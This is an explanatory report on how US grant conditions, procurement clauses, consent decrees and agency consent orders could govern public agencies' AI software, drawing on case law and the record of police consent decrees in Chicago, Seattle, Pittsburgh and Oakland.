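# Using public funding conditions and consent decrees to enforce safe AI deployment

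## How grants, contracts and consent decrees bind

Governments can set rules for artificial intelligence (AI) without passing a general statute. In the United States, they mostly do this by attaching terms to government grants and contracts, and by settling lawsuits and investigations on terms that a court or an agency can enforce. These terms may require an agency or a company to audit a system, disclose how it works or remedy the harm it causes. Unlike a statute, they bind only those who accept them, although refusing may mean losing money or going to trial.

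Suppose a state unemployment office wants software that scores every claim for likely fraud and freezes payment on claims above a certain score. Some people who have done nothing wrong will have their payments frozen, and a badly built system may freeze payments to one group far more often than to another. Suppose also that no law in the state deals with such software.

Federal grants pay for much of the administration of state unemployment offices, so Congress could require each office that takes the money to test scoring software before using it and to have a staff member review every freeze. That would be a *funding condition*, a term a recipient must accept and keep to receive a public grant. The office could also set requirements itself when it buys the software, using a *procurement term*, a clause in a government purchase contract that binds the seller. The clause might require the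 vendor to hand over its test results and repair faults at its own expense. The vendor would owe these duties, but the office would have to enforce them, which it might not do.

A consent decree would normally come later, after the software had done damage. Claimants might sue the state for cutting off their benefits without notice or a hearing, which the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of due process forbids. To avoid a trial, the state might agree to switch off the software, reopen the frozen claims and accept a *monitor*. A monitor is an outside person or team that checks compliance and reports to a court, an agency or the parties. If a judge enters that settlement as a court order, it becomes a *consent decree*, and the judge can punish a breach as contempt of court.

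Without the judge's order, the same bargain is a *settlement agreement*, a contract that ends a lawsuit or investigation. A court enforces it only if the agreement or the court provides for that. In *Kokkonen v. Guardian Life* (1994), the Supreme Court held that a federal court that has dismissed a case has no automatic power to enforce the settlement, so the injured side may have to file a new suit for breach of contract. A *consent order* is a settlement that an agency such as the Federal Trade Commission issues as its own order, with penalties for later breaches. The commission acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, so in this example its order would bind the vendor, perhaps for exaggerating the software's accuracy, but not the unemployment office.

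### From legal authority to exit

All five instruments depend on the same six steps, any of which can fail. The first is legal authority, which may be a power to spend or buy, or a law that somebody has arguably broken. The second is a bargain, in which the other side accepts terms in return for money or an end to the dispute. Third, the terms must set a standard definite enough for an outsider to tell whether the office has met it, such as "a trained examiner reviews each freeze within two working days" rather than "use the software responsibly." Fourth, somebody must check compliance, with access to records that the office or its vendor controls. Fifth, a breach must carry a sanction that the enforcer is willing to use, which is difficult with grants because cutting off the unemployment office's money would hurt the claimants the condition protects. The last step is exit, when the terms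 lapse or someone with the power to do so changes or cancels them.

The instruments differ most at the end of that chain.

| Instrument | Who can enforce it | What a breach costs | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding condition | The agency that made the grant; private people only where Congress clearly gave them a right to sue | Correction, repayment, termination of the grant, exclusion from future awards | The grant runs out, the recipient declines further money, or Congress or the agency drops the term |
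| Procurement term | The agency that made the purchase | Loss of payment, damages, termination, exclusion from future contracts | The contract expires, or the buyer drops or rewrites the clause |
| Consent decree | The parties, by asking the judge | Contempt, usually in the form of fines or compensation | The judge ends it, or it reaches a date or target in its own terms |
| Settlement agreement | The parties, usually by suing for breach of contract | Damages or an order to perform | It reaches its end date, or the parties release each other |
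| Consent order | The agency, with a federal court imposing the penalties | Civil penalties for each violation | It expires, or the agency reopens and changes it |

Sanctions for breaching a funding condition usually start mild. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Funding Conditions* (2026), a legal survey written for Congress, an agency may offer notice and a chance to correct the violation before it seeks repayment, ends the grant or debars the recipient from future awards. A claimant whose payments the software froze can rarely sue over the breach, because courts allow such private suits only where the statute unmistakably confers individual rights. The Supreme Court found such rights in 2023 in a law protecting nursing home residents from unnecessary restraints, but not in 2025 in a Medicaid provision on patients' choice of provider.

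Liability under a funding condition also extends only to the party that accepted it. In *Landor v. Louisiana Department of Corrections and Public Safety* (2026), a prisoner sought damages from two state prison officials personally under a religious freedom law that applies to prisons with federal funding. The Court rejected the claim because only the officials' employer had accepted the conditions. It suggested that Congress could instead press prisons to have their employees sign separate contracts consenting to such suits. By the same reasoning, a funding condition would not by itself make the unemployment office's vendor liable for bad software, since the vendor took no grant. The condition would have to require the office to write that responsibility into its purchase contract.

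Contempt is a stronger sanction than most because a judge controls it and can increase the penalty. Civil contempt is meant to compel compliance, typically through a fine that grows each day until the party obeys, or to compensate the other side. Criminal contempt punishes past defiance and can mean jail. Both require a clear order, and a judge will not normally find civil contempt if there is fair ground for doubt about whether the decree forbade the conduct. People who benefit from a decree but were not parties to it generally cannot enforce it. If the claimants had sued the unemployment office themselves, they could go back to the judge, but if the federal government had sued on their behalf, they would have to rely on the government to do so.

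Breaching a Federal Trade Commission order carries a civil penalty that now exceeds $50,000 per violation. Each day of a continuing failure to comply counts as a separate violation. The government must sue in federal court to collect.

### Limits on federal grant conditions

Congress has broad power to set conditions on federal funding. In *United States v. Butler* (1936), the Supreme Court held that Congress may spend for the general welfare even on matters outside its other powers. The Court has since upheld conditions requiring libraries to filter internet access and universities to admit military recruiters. This matters for state governments' use of AI because Congress may not order a state to adopt a policy on fraud-scoring software, but it may offer to pay the state to adopt one.

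Under the *clear-notice rule*, Congress must state the conditions on a grant to a state unambiguously before the state accepts the money. The rule comes from *Pennhurst State School and Hospital v. Halderman* (1981). A federal statute gave states money for services to people with developmental disabilities, and one section declared that they had a right to "appropriate treatment" in the "least restrictive" setting. A lower court read that section as binding on Pennsylvania, which had accepted the money. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, describing spending legislation as "much in the nature of a contract" and reasoning that a state cannot knowingly accept terms it cannot determine.

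Several facts weighed against the claim. The section consisted of congressional findings and contained no conditional wording, while other sections explicitly imposed conditions. The federal department could not withhold funds from a state that fell short of the findings. Pennsylvania had received only $1.6 million in 1976, far too little to pay for the treatment at issue, and the U.S. Supreme Court thought it implausible that Congress had implicitly imposed so large a burden. The Court added that Congress may not surprise states with conditions after they have accepted the money.

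AI policy uses terms similar to "appropriate treatment". A statute that gave the unemployment office money on condition that its software be "trustworthy", with no test or threshold, would invite the *Pennhurst* objection. Courts have not settled whether an agency could fix the problem by regulation. Between 2022 and 2024, three federal appeals courts refused to enforce a pandemic relief condition that barred states from using the money to offset tax cuts "directly or indirectly", according to the Congressional Research Service. The Fifth Circuit held that a later Treasury regulation could not cure ambiguous statutory text. The Eleventh Circuit thought that regulations can sometimes fill gaps, but that this statute gave the Treasury nothing definite to build on. The difference between those positions could decide a case about a technical subject like software testing, where Congress would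 probably want to leave the detail to an agency.

States must have clear notice of the penalty as well as the duty. In *Arlington Central School District v. Murphy* (2006), parents who had won a special education case sought their expert's fees. The congressional committee report said the statute covered such fees, but the statute itself mentioned only attorneys' fees and costs. The Court held that the text had to make the liability clear to states. Claimants challenging fraud-scoring software would very likely need an expert too.

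*South Dakota v. Dole* (1987) supplies the general test. Congress had directed the secretary of transportation to withhold a share of highway money from any state that let people under 21 buy alcohol, and South Dakota, which sold weak beer to 19-year-olds, sued. Chief Justice William Rehnquist's opinion, as Teaching American History's *South Dakota v. Dole* reproduces it, yields five requirements:

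1. The spending must serve the general welfare, on which courts defer heavily to Congress.
2. Congress must state the condition unambiguously.
3. The condition must relate to the federal interest in the programme.
4. No other part of the Constitution may stand in the way.
5. The financial pressure must not be so great that it "turns into compulsion".

The drinking-age condition met all five requirements. Young people were driving across state lines to drink, and safe travel was a main purpose of highway spending. South Dakota stood to lose 5 percent of certain highway grants, which Rehnquist called "relatively mild encouragement". When the state pointed out that nearly every state had complied, Rehnquist replied that a condition's success does not make it coercive.

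The relatedness requirement has been easy to meet. The Supreme Court has never struck down a condition for failing it, according to the Congressional Research Service, and appeals courts require little more than a reasonable connection. A rule about fraud software would easily pass if attached to unemployment money but might fail if attached to highway money. In *The AI Preemption Executive Order's BEAD Strategy Faces Steep Legal Hurdles*, McGrail (2026) applied the five requirements to a federal attempt to tie broadband grants to state AI laws.

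Coercion remained a theoretical limit until *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius* (*NFIB*) in 2012. The Affordable Care Act expanded Medicaid, the joint federal and state health programme for people on low incomes, and a state that refused the expansion risked losing all its existing Medicaid money. Seven justices found this unconstitutional. Writing for himself and two others, Chief Justice John Roberts stressed that the expansion amounted to a new programme and that the funds at risk made up more than a tenth of most states' total revenue, against less than half a percent of South Dakota's budget in *Dole*. He called the threat a "gun to the head" but, as the Congressional Research Service's *Medicaid and Federal Grant Conditions After NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012) noted, declined to say how small a threat could be and still be coercive. Few other federal programmes come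 near Medicaid's size. The unemployment office's administrative grant is nowhere near it, so a state would struggle to call its loss coercive unless Congress also put other large grants at risk.

Private recipients such as universities and laboratories probably cannot use the coercion argument, since it protects states. They have a different protection, set out in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International, Inc.* (2013). Congress had attached two conditions to money for fighting HIV/AIDS abroad. Recipients could not spend the money promoting prostitution, and they had to have a policy explicitly opposing it. Several health organisations wished to stay neutral, partly because they worked with prostitutes. They challenged the second condition and won. Congress may define what its programme pays for, but it may not use the money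 to regulate a recipient's speech outside the programme. The required policy did this because an organisation cannot hold an official position only while doing grant-funded work.

The opinion concedes that the line "is hardly clear", because a government can describe almost any condition as part of the programme. It seems that a grant can require a laboratory to test the models the grant funds, but not to endorse the government's views on AI risk. It is harder to say whether a grant can require the laboratory to publish safety findings about models it built with private money.

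All these limits apply whether Congress or an agency writes the condition, and an agency also needs authorisation from Congress for any condition it imposes. A recipient contesting the loss of a grant may have trouble finding the right court. In two interim rulings in 2025, the Supreme Court indicated that ordinary federal trial courts probably cannot order the government to resume payments on a terminated grant, and that such claims belong in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears contract disputes with the government. A challenge to the policy behind the termination may still go to an ordinary court. One dispute can therefore require two lawsuits, which strengthens the agency's position against a recipient that needs the money soon.

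### Why a decree needs a legal violation, and how it ends

A judge needs more than the parties' agreement to issue a consent decree. In *Local No. 93 v. City of Cleveland* (1986), the Supreme Court held that a decree must resolve a dispute within the court's jurisdiction, stay within the general scope of the case and further the aims of the law behind the complaint. Within those bounds, the parties may agree to more than the judge could have ordered after a trial. The defendant need not admit anything, but there must be a plausible claim that it broke an existing law.

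Police cases follow this order closely. A 1994 law lets the U.S. Department of Justice sue police agencies over repeated violations of rights. The department's 2017 report, *The Civil Rights Division's Pattern and Practice Police Reform Work*, describes an investigation, then public findings of a violation, and only then negotiation over a decree. When the problems are narrower and a city seems able to reform without continuing supervision, the department has sometimes accepted a memorandum of agreement, which is enforceable in federal court as a contract.

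An unemployment office's AI software may be inaccurate and its vendor secretive, but neither fact alone gives anyone grounds to sue. A claimant needs an actual or imminent injury and a law that forbids it. A funding condition or procurement term can require testing before the system processes its first claim. A consent decree can require the same testing, and often more, but usually only after the harm has started.

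Suits that seek court orders against continuing violations by public institutions are called institutional reform litigation. *Settling Through Consent Decree in Prison Reform Litigation*, a Boston College Law Review note, traces their growth to *Brown v. Board of Education* in 1954. Consent decrees in these suits can last for years, and conditions change. Federal procedure lets a judge relieve a party of an order when continuing to apply it is no longer fair. The leading decision on changing a decree is *Rufo v. Inmates of Suffolk County Jail*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1992. Officials in Boston had agreed to build a new jail with single cells. In 1989, during construction, the sheriff asked to put two men in each of 197 cells, which would raise the jail's capacity to 610 male detainees. The Court held that an older test, which required proof of a "grievous wrong", does not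 govern institutional reform decrees.

Under *Rufo*, the party seeking a change must first show a significant change in facts or in law. For instance, new facts may make compliance much more onerous, or unforeseen obstacles may make the decree unworkable. The new terms must then fit the problem. The U.S. Supreme Court said judges should not reduce a decree to the minimum the Constitution requires, but should defer to local officials within these limits. If a recession tripled the number of claims, the unemployment office could reasonably ask for more than two days to review each freeze. It could not ask to abolish human review on the ground that the Constitution never required it. A party that foresaw the change when it signed will ordinarily get no relief, so a routine software update would be weak grounds for modifying the decree.

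*Rufo* concerned a public institution. Goldfarb (1997), in *Keeping Rufo in Its Cell*, found that lower courts were already divided over whether the flexible standard should apply to other decrees, including those in antitrust cases. A company under a decree about its AI products might therefore face a stricter test than a public agency would.

*Horne v. Flores* (2009) made it easier for public bodies to end court supervision. Families in Nogales, Arizona, had won a judgment that the state was failing pupils who were still learning English, in breach of a federal education statute. The trial judge ordered the state to fix its funding and at one point imposed daily fines for delay. State officials later argued that new teaching methods and other reforms had changed the circumstances. The lower courts focused on whether funding had risen as the orders required. The Supreme Court ruled, five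 to four, that this focus was too narrow and that they should have asked whether the state was now complying with the federal statute by any means. Once a state has put a durable remedy in place, further enforcement is improper. The majority worried that long-running orders restrict newly elected officials, and that officials sometimes consent to decrees because they want the policies or funding that a decree would impose on their successors.

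*Horne* arose from a contested judgment, but its reasoning extends to consent decrees, where it is in tension with *Rufo*. Under *Rufo*, judges should not reduce a decree to the legal minimum, yet under *Horne* they should stop enforcing it once the public body durably meets that minimum. The two can be reconciled if *Rufo* governs changes while the violation persists and *Horne* governs release after the state has cured it. On that reading, the unemployment office could leave its decree once it reliably gave claimants notice and a fair hearing. Any duty to publish error rates or admit outside auditors would then end with the decree, unless the state had written that duty into law or into its next software contract.

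## Police consent decrees: how they work and what they changed

Policing provides the fullest recent record of what a decree can change in a public agency. Campbell (2025), in *What Does Federal Oversight Do to Policing and Public Safety?*, counts more than 70 federal investigations of local police departments since 1994. A police decree turns a broad legal duty, such as using only reasonable force, into specific rules for thousands of employees. A decree over a public agency's AI software would have to do the same.

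### From the 1994 statute to a court order in Chicago

The federal police cases rest on a 1994 law, passed three years after a bystander filmed Los Angeles officers beating Rodney King, a Black motorist. It is now codified at 34 U.S.C. 12601, though older studies call it section 14141. It forbids police agencies to engage in a "pattern or practice" of conduct that deprives people of their rights under the Constitution or federal law, so lawyers call a federal case under it a *pattern-or-practice suit*. A single unlawful shooting, however grave, does not meet that standard. The court can order reforms but cannot award damages.

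Justice Department investigators read a police agency's policies and training materials, review its records, interview officers and residents, and sometimes ride along on patrol. Campbell recounts that in Seattle, the Justice Department announced its investigation in March 2011 and published its findings that December, and the city entered a decree in July 2012. Chanin (2015), in *Examining the Sustainability of Pattern or Practice Police Misconduct Reform*, found that the department investigated 42 jurisdictions between 1994 and 2008 and sought formal reform in 24, most of which settled rather than fought.

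Chicago followed this path only part of the way. The Justice Department opened its investigation in December 2015, after the city released a video of an officer shooting Laquan McDonald, a Black 17-year-old, 16 times. In January 2017 the department published findings of unconstitutional force, but the administration that took office days later did not pursue a decree. The Illinois attorney general instead sued the city in federal court that August, relying on other civil rights laws because the 1994 statute does not let states sue. The federal government is not a party to the decree that followed.

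That decree took effect on 1 March 2019. Its numbered paragraphs cover the use of force, training, supervision, discipline, hiring, crisis intervention, data and several other areas. Of the original paragraphs, 552 contain requirements a monitor can check. The parties later added a section on street stops and loitering, which raised the number under review to 609 by the end of 2025.

### What the monitor does

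The judge appointed Maggie Hickey, a lawyer in private practice, as monitor on the day the decree took effect. Her team reviews draft policies and training materials, inspects records, surveys residents and reports to the judge twice a year, but it does not run the police department. The decree largely bars the team from commenting publicly on confidential material outside those reports.

Much of the work under the decree is negotiating documents. When the city writes a plan required by the decree, it must give the monitor and the Illinois attorney general the final draft at least 30 days before it takes effect. They have 30 days to comment, and everyone then has at least 30 more to resolve the comments. If that fails, a formal objection starts another 30 days of talks. Either party may then go to the judge, so a contested plan can easily take three months to reach court.

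Chicago's consent decree puts the burden of proof on the city. The Independent Monitoring Team's *Independent Monitoring Report 13* (2026) explains that Chicago is out of compliance with each paragraph of the decree until the monitor decides that the city has supplied enough evidence, and in time for others to review it. Good work therefore doesn't count unless someone documented it. This rule is sensible for an agency that controls its own records, and it would suit AI software even better.

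The monitor grades each paragraph at one of three levels. Preliminary compliance typically means the city has written an acceptable policy. Secondary compliance means it has adequately trained its staff on the policy. Full compliance means it has put the reform into practice. For paragraphs that involve no policy or training, preliminary compliance may mean having a framework and resources in place. The figures below cover the 552 original paragraphs, and the figure for each level includes paragraphs that have reached a higher level.

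| Level reached | What the city has typically shown | End of 2025 | End of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least preliminary | An acceptable written policy | 536 (97%) | 546 (99%) |
| At least secondary | Adequate training on the policy | 395 (72%) | 428 (78%) |
| Full | The reform works in practice | 146 (26%) | 188 (34%) |

The June figures come from the monitor's fourteenth report. Hecke (2026), in *CPD reaches preliminary compliance with 99% of federal consent decree requirements*, led with the top row, which is the least informative because it mainly reflects seven years of drafting policies. By subtraction, the city had a policy but not yet adequate training for 118 paragraphs, and for another 240 it had both but no proof that officers were following the policy. The city was in full compliance with 32 percent of all 609 paragraphs, according to WTTW News' *CPD Now in Full Compliance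 With 32% of Consent Decree* (2026).

Crisis intervention shows how far apart the first and last levels of compliance can be. The decree requires a timely response by specially trained officers to calls about people in a mental health crisis. In the second half of 2025, the department reached preliminary compliance with six of the crisis intervention paragraphs by developing a working definition of "timely". In the same report, the monitor found that too few of these calls were getting a specially trained officer. The city also finished its body camera policy in that period and moved up two levels on three paragraphs, but body camera violations remained one of the most common problems reviewers raised with officers. An agency under an AI decree could likewise reach the first level by adopting a software testing policy before it had tested any software.

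### Slow progress and open disputes

Chicago's police department missed more than 70 percent of its deadlines in the first year, according to NBC Chicago's *Chicago Police Missed More Than 70% of Deadlines in First Year*. A plan for the department's data systems, due within a year of the decree's start, was still a draft at the end of 2025. The department was in full compliance with 9 percent of the decree in mid-2024 and 16 percent six months later, according to WTTW News' *After 6 Years, CPD Now in Compliance With 16% of Consent Decree*. By February 2026 the latest published figure was 22 percent, and the federal judge called the pace too slow, according to WTTW's *CPD Compliance With Consent Decree ‘Too Slow’* (2026).

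Compliance rose by seven percentage points in the first half of 2026. At that rate the city would reach full compliance in about 2031, and it would then have to maintain it for one or two years before the decree could end. The decree's remaining paragraphs may well be harder to meet. Hickey has warned that the city still assigns too few people to the work, and supervisors told the monitoring team that staff shortages keep them from going to scenes, mentoring officers and finishing evaluations on time. Superintendent Larry Snelling, who led the department through most of the recent gains, retired in July 2026. Hickey called the change of leadership a test of whether the reforms are now part of how the department operates.

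Some obstacles lie outside the department's control. Chicago's largest police union has fought the city for more than two years over whether officers facing serious discipline can take their cases to an arbitrator instead of the Police Board, the civilian body that normally decides them. During the litigation, the board heard only the cases of officers who agreed to its procedures. When the dispute reached the state's highest court, the Illinois attorney general said the future of police reform was at stake, WTTW News' *Fate of Chicago Police Reform Push at Stake* (2026) reported. The union did not negotiate the decree, but its contract with the city can determine whether a central part of the decree works. A software vendor's contract could similarly undermine an AI decree if it let the vendor withhold test results.

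Another dispute concerns who investigates when an officer kills someone. The monitor's latest report treated the revised policies on shootings and deaths involving officers, which took effect on 30 June, as one of the main developments. In November a coalition of reform groups accused the department of violating the decree by refusing to let an outside agency investigate deaths that officers cause. According to WTTW News' *CPD’s Refusal to Allow Outside Agency to Investigate Deaths Caused by Officers* (2026), the coalition plans to ask the judge to order compliance. Its members are not parties to the state's suit, but they brought their own suits and won the right to enforce the decree in a 2018 agreement, so enforcement does not depend entirely on the attorney general.

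### Why the effects are hard to measure

A department can comply with a decree or treat people better without doing both. Researchers have struggled to find out whether decrees improve how people are treated, mainly because the Justice Department does not choose its targets at random. It investigates departments after a scandal, a run of complaints or an organised campaign. These departments already differ from others before the investigation, so a simple comparison with other cities reveals little about a decree's effect. Also, if investigators arrive after an unusually bad year, the next year will probably look better even if they achieve nothing.

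The usual measures have faults. Complaints can fall because officers behave better or because residents have given up on complaining, and they can rise because a decree has made filing easier. Force reports depend on what a department counts as force, and Washington, DC changed its definitions so much between 1998 and 2005 that Chanin could not consistently compare the years before and after reform. Official sources miss about half of killings by police, even though killings are harder to hide.

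Events unrelated to a decree also affect survey results. In Chicago, the monitor's measure of public trust in the police fell from 37 percent in early 2020 to 20 percent in 2022, then rose to 35 percent in 2024. The pandemic and the national protests over George Floyd's murder fell between the first two surveys. Whether trust appears to have improved by 2024 therefore depends on which of the earlier surveys is used as the baseline.

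### Lawsuits, killings and what lasted

*Police Consent Decrees and Section 1983 Civil Rights Litigation* (Powell, Meitl and Worrall, 2017) examined lawsuits filed under Section 1983, the federal law that lets people sue local officials for violating their constitutional rights. It followed 23 jurisdictions that the Justice Department had targeted and found that intervention may have brought "modest reductions" in the risk of new filings. Studying only targeted jurisdictions avoids comparing them with very different departments, but leaves no untouched group to show what would have happened without intervention. Filings also depend on whether victims can find a lawyer. *John L. Worrall*, the Crime and Justice Research Alliance's summary of the findings, adds that the benefit may not last.

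Goh (2020) studied killings by police using Fatal Encounters, a database compiled from press reports, public records and volunteers' contributions. The data covered more than 900 police departments from 2000 to 2016, 36 of which had experienced federal intervention. Taken together, consent decrees addressing the use of force showed little sign of reducing killings. Killings fell by 29 percent under decrees with a court-appointed monitoring team, but did not change significantly under decrees without one. They rose by 85 percent in departments that received only a technical assistance letter, which recommends reforms without requiring them. Goh suggests that officers may have seen the letters as a token punishment.

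Goh's result suggests that the monitor makes the difference, but 36 departments is a small number to divide among several kinds of intervention, and a few deaths can produce a large percentage change in a department that kills rarely. Judges may also be more likely to appoint monitors where public pressure for reform is already strong. The 85 percent rise is stronger evidence that advisory letters do not work than that they cause deaths.

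Chanin asked whether improvements last after outside oversight ends. Of the 24 departments that had entered formal reform by 2008, 11 had reached substantial compliance, and only three of those were able and willing to share their data. All three had agreed to reforms over excessive force, Pittsburgh through a consent decree and the other two through memoranda of agreement. Departments that share their data may be better run than those that refuse, and Chanin draws no causal conclusions from the figures.

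Policing in Pittsburgh got worse after the city's consent decree, which ran from 1997 to 2002. Allegations against officers averaged 556 a year under the decree and 822 a year over the next six years. A year after court supervision ended, researchers had found the reforms intact and Robert McNeilly, the chief who had carried them out, still in office. A new mayor replaced McNeilly in 2006, and the mayor's office was not interested in his offer to stay on to smooth the transition. Officers used force an average of 1,033 times a year in McNeilly's last three years and 1,427 times a year over the next seven, while internal discipline declined.

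Washington's record is harder to interpret. Allegations rose throughout the seven years of its agreement, perhaps because complaining had become easier. They then jumped from 771 in 2007 to 1,259 in 2009, the first full year without federal supervision. Chanin doubts that an easier complaint process explains a jump that late. But successful lawsuits over force, excluding two large protest cases, fell during the agreement and stayed low afterwards.

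Cincinnati's gains lasted after its agreement ended in 2007. Police used force 46 percent less often in 2012 than in 2002, while crime rates stayed fairly stable. Allegations of excessive force were 36 percent lower in 2012 than in the last full year of federal supervision. This drop is more convincing than most falls in complaints because the city had meanwhile begun accepting complaints by phone, by email and anonymously, which made them easier to file. Cincinnati had also signed a separate settlement with community groups and the local police union that covered crime strategy and community relations as well as force. That settlement may explain why the reforms lasted, but one city is not enough evidence to prove it.

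### Whether oversight raises crime

Officers who fear scrutiny may stop doing useful work, which researchers call de-policing. *Policing the Police* (Devi and Fryer, 2020) compared investigations that followed a "viral" incident of deadly force with those that did not. Homicide and total crime rose sharply after the investigations that followed a viral incident, but fell after the others. Devi and Fryer attribute almost 900 extra homicides and almost 34,000 extra felonies to the investigations that followed viral incidents, and think the most likely cause is a sudden drop in police activity. In Chicago, contacts between police and civilians fell by almost 90 percent in the month after the Justice Department announced its investigation.

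The estimate rests on only a handful of cities, and in all of them the investigation coincided with public outrage. Campbell notes that other researchers have argued that studies like this one confuse the effects of oversight with those of outrage. Chicago officers also had to start filling in a much longer form for each street stop in January 2016, under a separate agreement with the American Civil Liberties Union.

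Campbell's study avoids part of the problem, because Seattle's investigation came with little public anger and did not yet require officers to change anything. Officers knew only that they were being watched, and they cut the stops they made on their own initiative by 24 percent. Campbell found no detectable increase in serious crime and could rule out a rise of more than 2 or 3 percent. Over 90 percent of the reduction came from traffic and suspicious-activity stops, which suggests that officers gave up the stops that did least to prevent crime. However, the study covers only one city and measures the effect of the investigation, not of the decree that followed.

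Rushin and Edwards (2017), in *De-Policing*, found that some kinds of crime increased after federal intervention, mainly in the first years, and that the increase later faded. Edwards and Rushin (2025), in *De-Policing*, used a much larger dataset and newer methods and found no evidence of de-policing. They also found that crime in the targeted cities eventually fell relative to the comparison group. The newer result deserves more weight, but it does not rule out a temporary surge in cities like Chicago, since an average across dozens of departments can hide a few bad cases.

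### Cost and the critics' case

Cities under a decree pay for the monitor as well as their own compliance. Chicago's contract with Hickey's team was initially capped at $2.85 million a year. New Orleans hired a law firm to monitor its 2013 decree for about $7.9 million over four years, and then-mayor Mitch Landrieu expected the whole decree to cost the city about $55 million over five years. The monitor is a small part of the spending in both cities, where training time, new supervisors and data systems cost far more. WTTW News puts Chicago's total spending on reform in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

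Organisations that represent or defend police officers have published some of the sharpest criticism. The Law Enforcement Legal Defense Fund (LELDF), which supports officers facing legal action, argues in *Police Reform by Decree* (2023) that decrees cost too much, set unachievable goals and expand beyond the violations that justified them. In *Evaluating Police Consent Decrees* (2026), the Peace Officers Research Association of California (PORAC), a federation of police unions and associations, calls decrees the most burdensome and expensive model of reform and objects that monitors have a financial interest in prolonging them.

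Chicago's decree offers some support for the complaint about expansion. It has already gained a section on street stops, and the parties have been considering whether to add traffic stops. The monitor's report for late 2025 lists among the achievements the distribution of cards and magnets with phone numbers for employee counselling, which is worthwhile but only distantly related to unconstitutional force. On paperwork, Campbell found that Seattle officers wrote arrest reports 26 percent longer after the investigation, an increase of 42 words, which could be a burden or better evidence depending on their content.

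PORAC's evidence on crime is weaker. PORAC compares the three years before a decree with the three years after in Seattle, New Orleans, Albuquerque and Cleveland, and attributes higher violent crime to limits on stops, arrests and force. Without comparison cities, this method cannot separate a decree's effects from other changes, such as the rise in murder across much of the United States in 2015 and 2016. Campbell used much finer data from Seattle and found that officers there could make far fewer stops without a detectable rise in serious crime.

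The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, reviewed a range of indicators in *Is the Chicago Consent Decree Working?* and found no appreciable effect on police conduct or on public opinion of the department. So few of the decree's reforms are in daily practice that defenders can rightly reply it has hardly had a fair test. But a city that has paid for more than seven years of supervision might reasonably count the delay itself as a failure.

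Defenders of consent decrees point to Seattle, where the Department of Justice originally estimated that about 20 percent of the force police officers used was unconstitutional. A court filing published by the department takes that estimate as its starting point and describes a transformed organisation. The department's *Following Significant Policing Reform Progress, Federal Judge Terminates Most Consent Decree* credits the reforms with a 60 percent reduction in serious force. Both documents come from parties that wanted to show the judge and the public a success, and neither figure has a comparison group. Still, a reduction that large in the conduct that prompted the suit is hard to dismiss as a change only on paper.

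Misconduct is expensive as well. Washington, D.C., paid $34.4 million to resolve lawsuits over its policing of two sets of protests, in 2001 and 2002. Preventing one such episode would save enough to cover a monitor's fees for years, though nobody can predict which decrees will do so. The critics partly won their argument about monitors' incentives in 2021, when Attorney General Merrick Garland told the Justice Department to seek fee caps and fixed terms for monitors in new decrees.

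### Early intervention systems

Since the 1990s, many police consent decrees have required departments to use software called an *early intervention system*, a database that flags officers whose records suggest a risk of misconduct. Pittsburgh's 1997 decree called for one, and so does Chicago's. The system typically gathers reports of force, complaints, lawsuits, vehicle crashes and sick leave for each officer. When an officer's record reaches a set threshold, the system sends a supervisor an alert, which is not supposed to be a punishment. The supervisor reviews the file and may arrange counselling, retraining or closer supervision.

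The simplest systems flag officers who reach a fixed threshold, such as three uses of force in six months. This rule is easy to explain, but it tends to flag busy officers in violent districts and miss a problem officer on a quiet shift. Other systems compare each officer with colleagues on similar assignments. A third type uses a statistical model trained on past cases to estimate who is likely to be involved in a serious incident. *Identifying Police Officers at Risk of Adverse Events* (Carton et al., 2016) describes such a model, built with the police in Charlotte, North Carolina. Compared with the department's existing thresholds, the model correctly flagged about 12 percent more of the officers who went on to have an adverse event and produced about 32 percent fewer false alarms.

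A better model does not help if the records are late or nobody acts on the alert. In Chicago at the end of 2025, the unit that reviews uses of force had a backlog, and the supervisors who would respond to alerts were already short of time. Washington had an early intervention system when federal supervision ended in 2008, yet police arrested more than 90 of the city's officers between 2009 and 2012. Samuel Walker, a scholar of police accountability whom Chanin cites, thought the arrests cast serious doubt on whether the city's accountability procedures were working at all.

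The three compliance levels fit this kind of software poorly. A department can write a policy for its system, train every sergeant to use it and show that sergeants answer each alert on time without knowing whether the system flags the right officers. To find out, someone has to compare the flags with what the officers later did, as Carton and colleagues did in Charlotte. A monitor is unlikely to do this unless the decree requires it.

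## How police consent decrees end

An agency's duties under a consent decree end with the decree, so it matters who can end one and what they must prove. Judges decided whether to end the decrees in Oakland and Baltimore in 2026. In Minneapolis and Louisville, the Justice Department effectively made that decision alone by abandoning its suits before any judge had approved the settlements.

### Release in Oakland, refusal in Baltimore

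Oakland's case began in 2000, when a rookie officer reported that colleagues nicknamed the Riders were beating people, planting evidence and falsifying reports in a mostly Black part of the city. Prosecutors charged four officers. One fled, and two juries failed to convict the other three. In 2003 the city settled a suit by 119 people for $11 million and came under federal oversight, according to ABC News' *Judge ends federal oversight of Oakland police department after 23 years* (2026). The city agreed to 51 reforms covering force, discipline, training and internal investigations. The document is titled a settlement agreement, but it worked as a consent decree because a federal judge entered it as an order.

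Barmann (2026), in *Oakland Police Department's 23-Year-Long Federal Oversight Is Over*, writes that supervision of Oakland's police was originally expected to last five to seven years. New scandals kept extending it. In 2016 officers exchanged racist memes, and several were caught up in a scandal over the sexual exploitation of an underage girl. In 2022 the judge, William Orrick, started a one-year trial period that could have ended in the department's release from oversight. That same year, two rookie officers chased a driver at up to 100 miles an hour without lights or siren, and the crash that followed killed a bystander. Early in 2023 the mayor fired the police chief after investigators faulted his handling of officer misconduct, and the department was not released. James Beere, who became chief in July 2026, was the 16th person to lead the department under federal oversight, and that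 much turnover would make any reform hard to sustain.

In May 2026 the monitor, Robert Warshaw, reported that the department had met all 51 requirements at once for the first time. By September he had found that it was again failing to finish 85 percent of its investigations into serious misconduct within 180 days, as required. Some civil rights groups asked Orrick to wait at least another year. The plaintiffs' lawyers pointed out the shortfall but did not oppose release, and Beere said that many of the late cases were complex shootings by officers. On 29 September Orrick ended the supervision, saying that the court should "get out of the way". Oversight passed to the Oakland Police Commission, a civilian body that the city's voters created in 2016.

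Orrick's decision is defensible, because a few late investigations are not a constitutional violation and a department that must meet 51 targets at once may never do so for long. But four months is a short time to judge whether a remedy will last, especially when the requirement the department fell short on concerned its ability to investigate itself.

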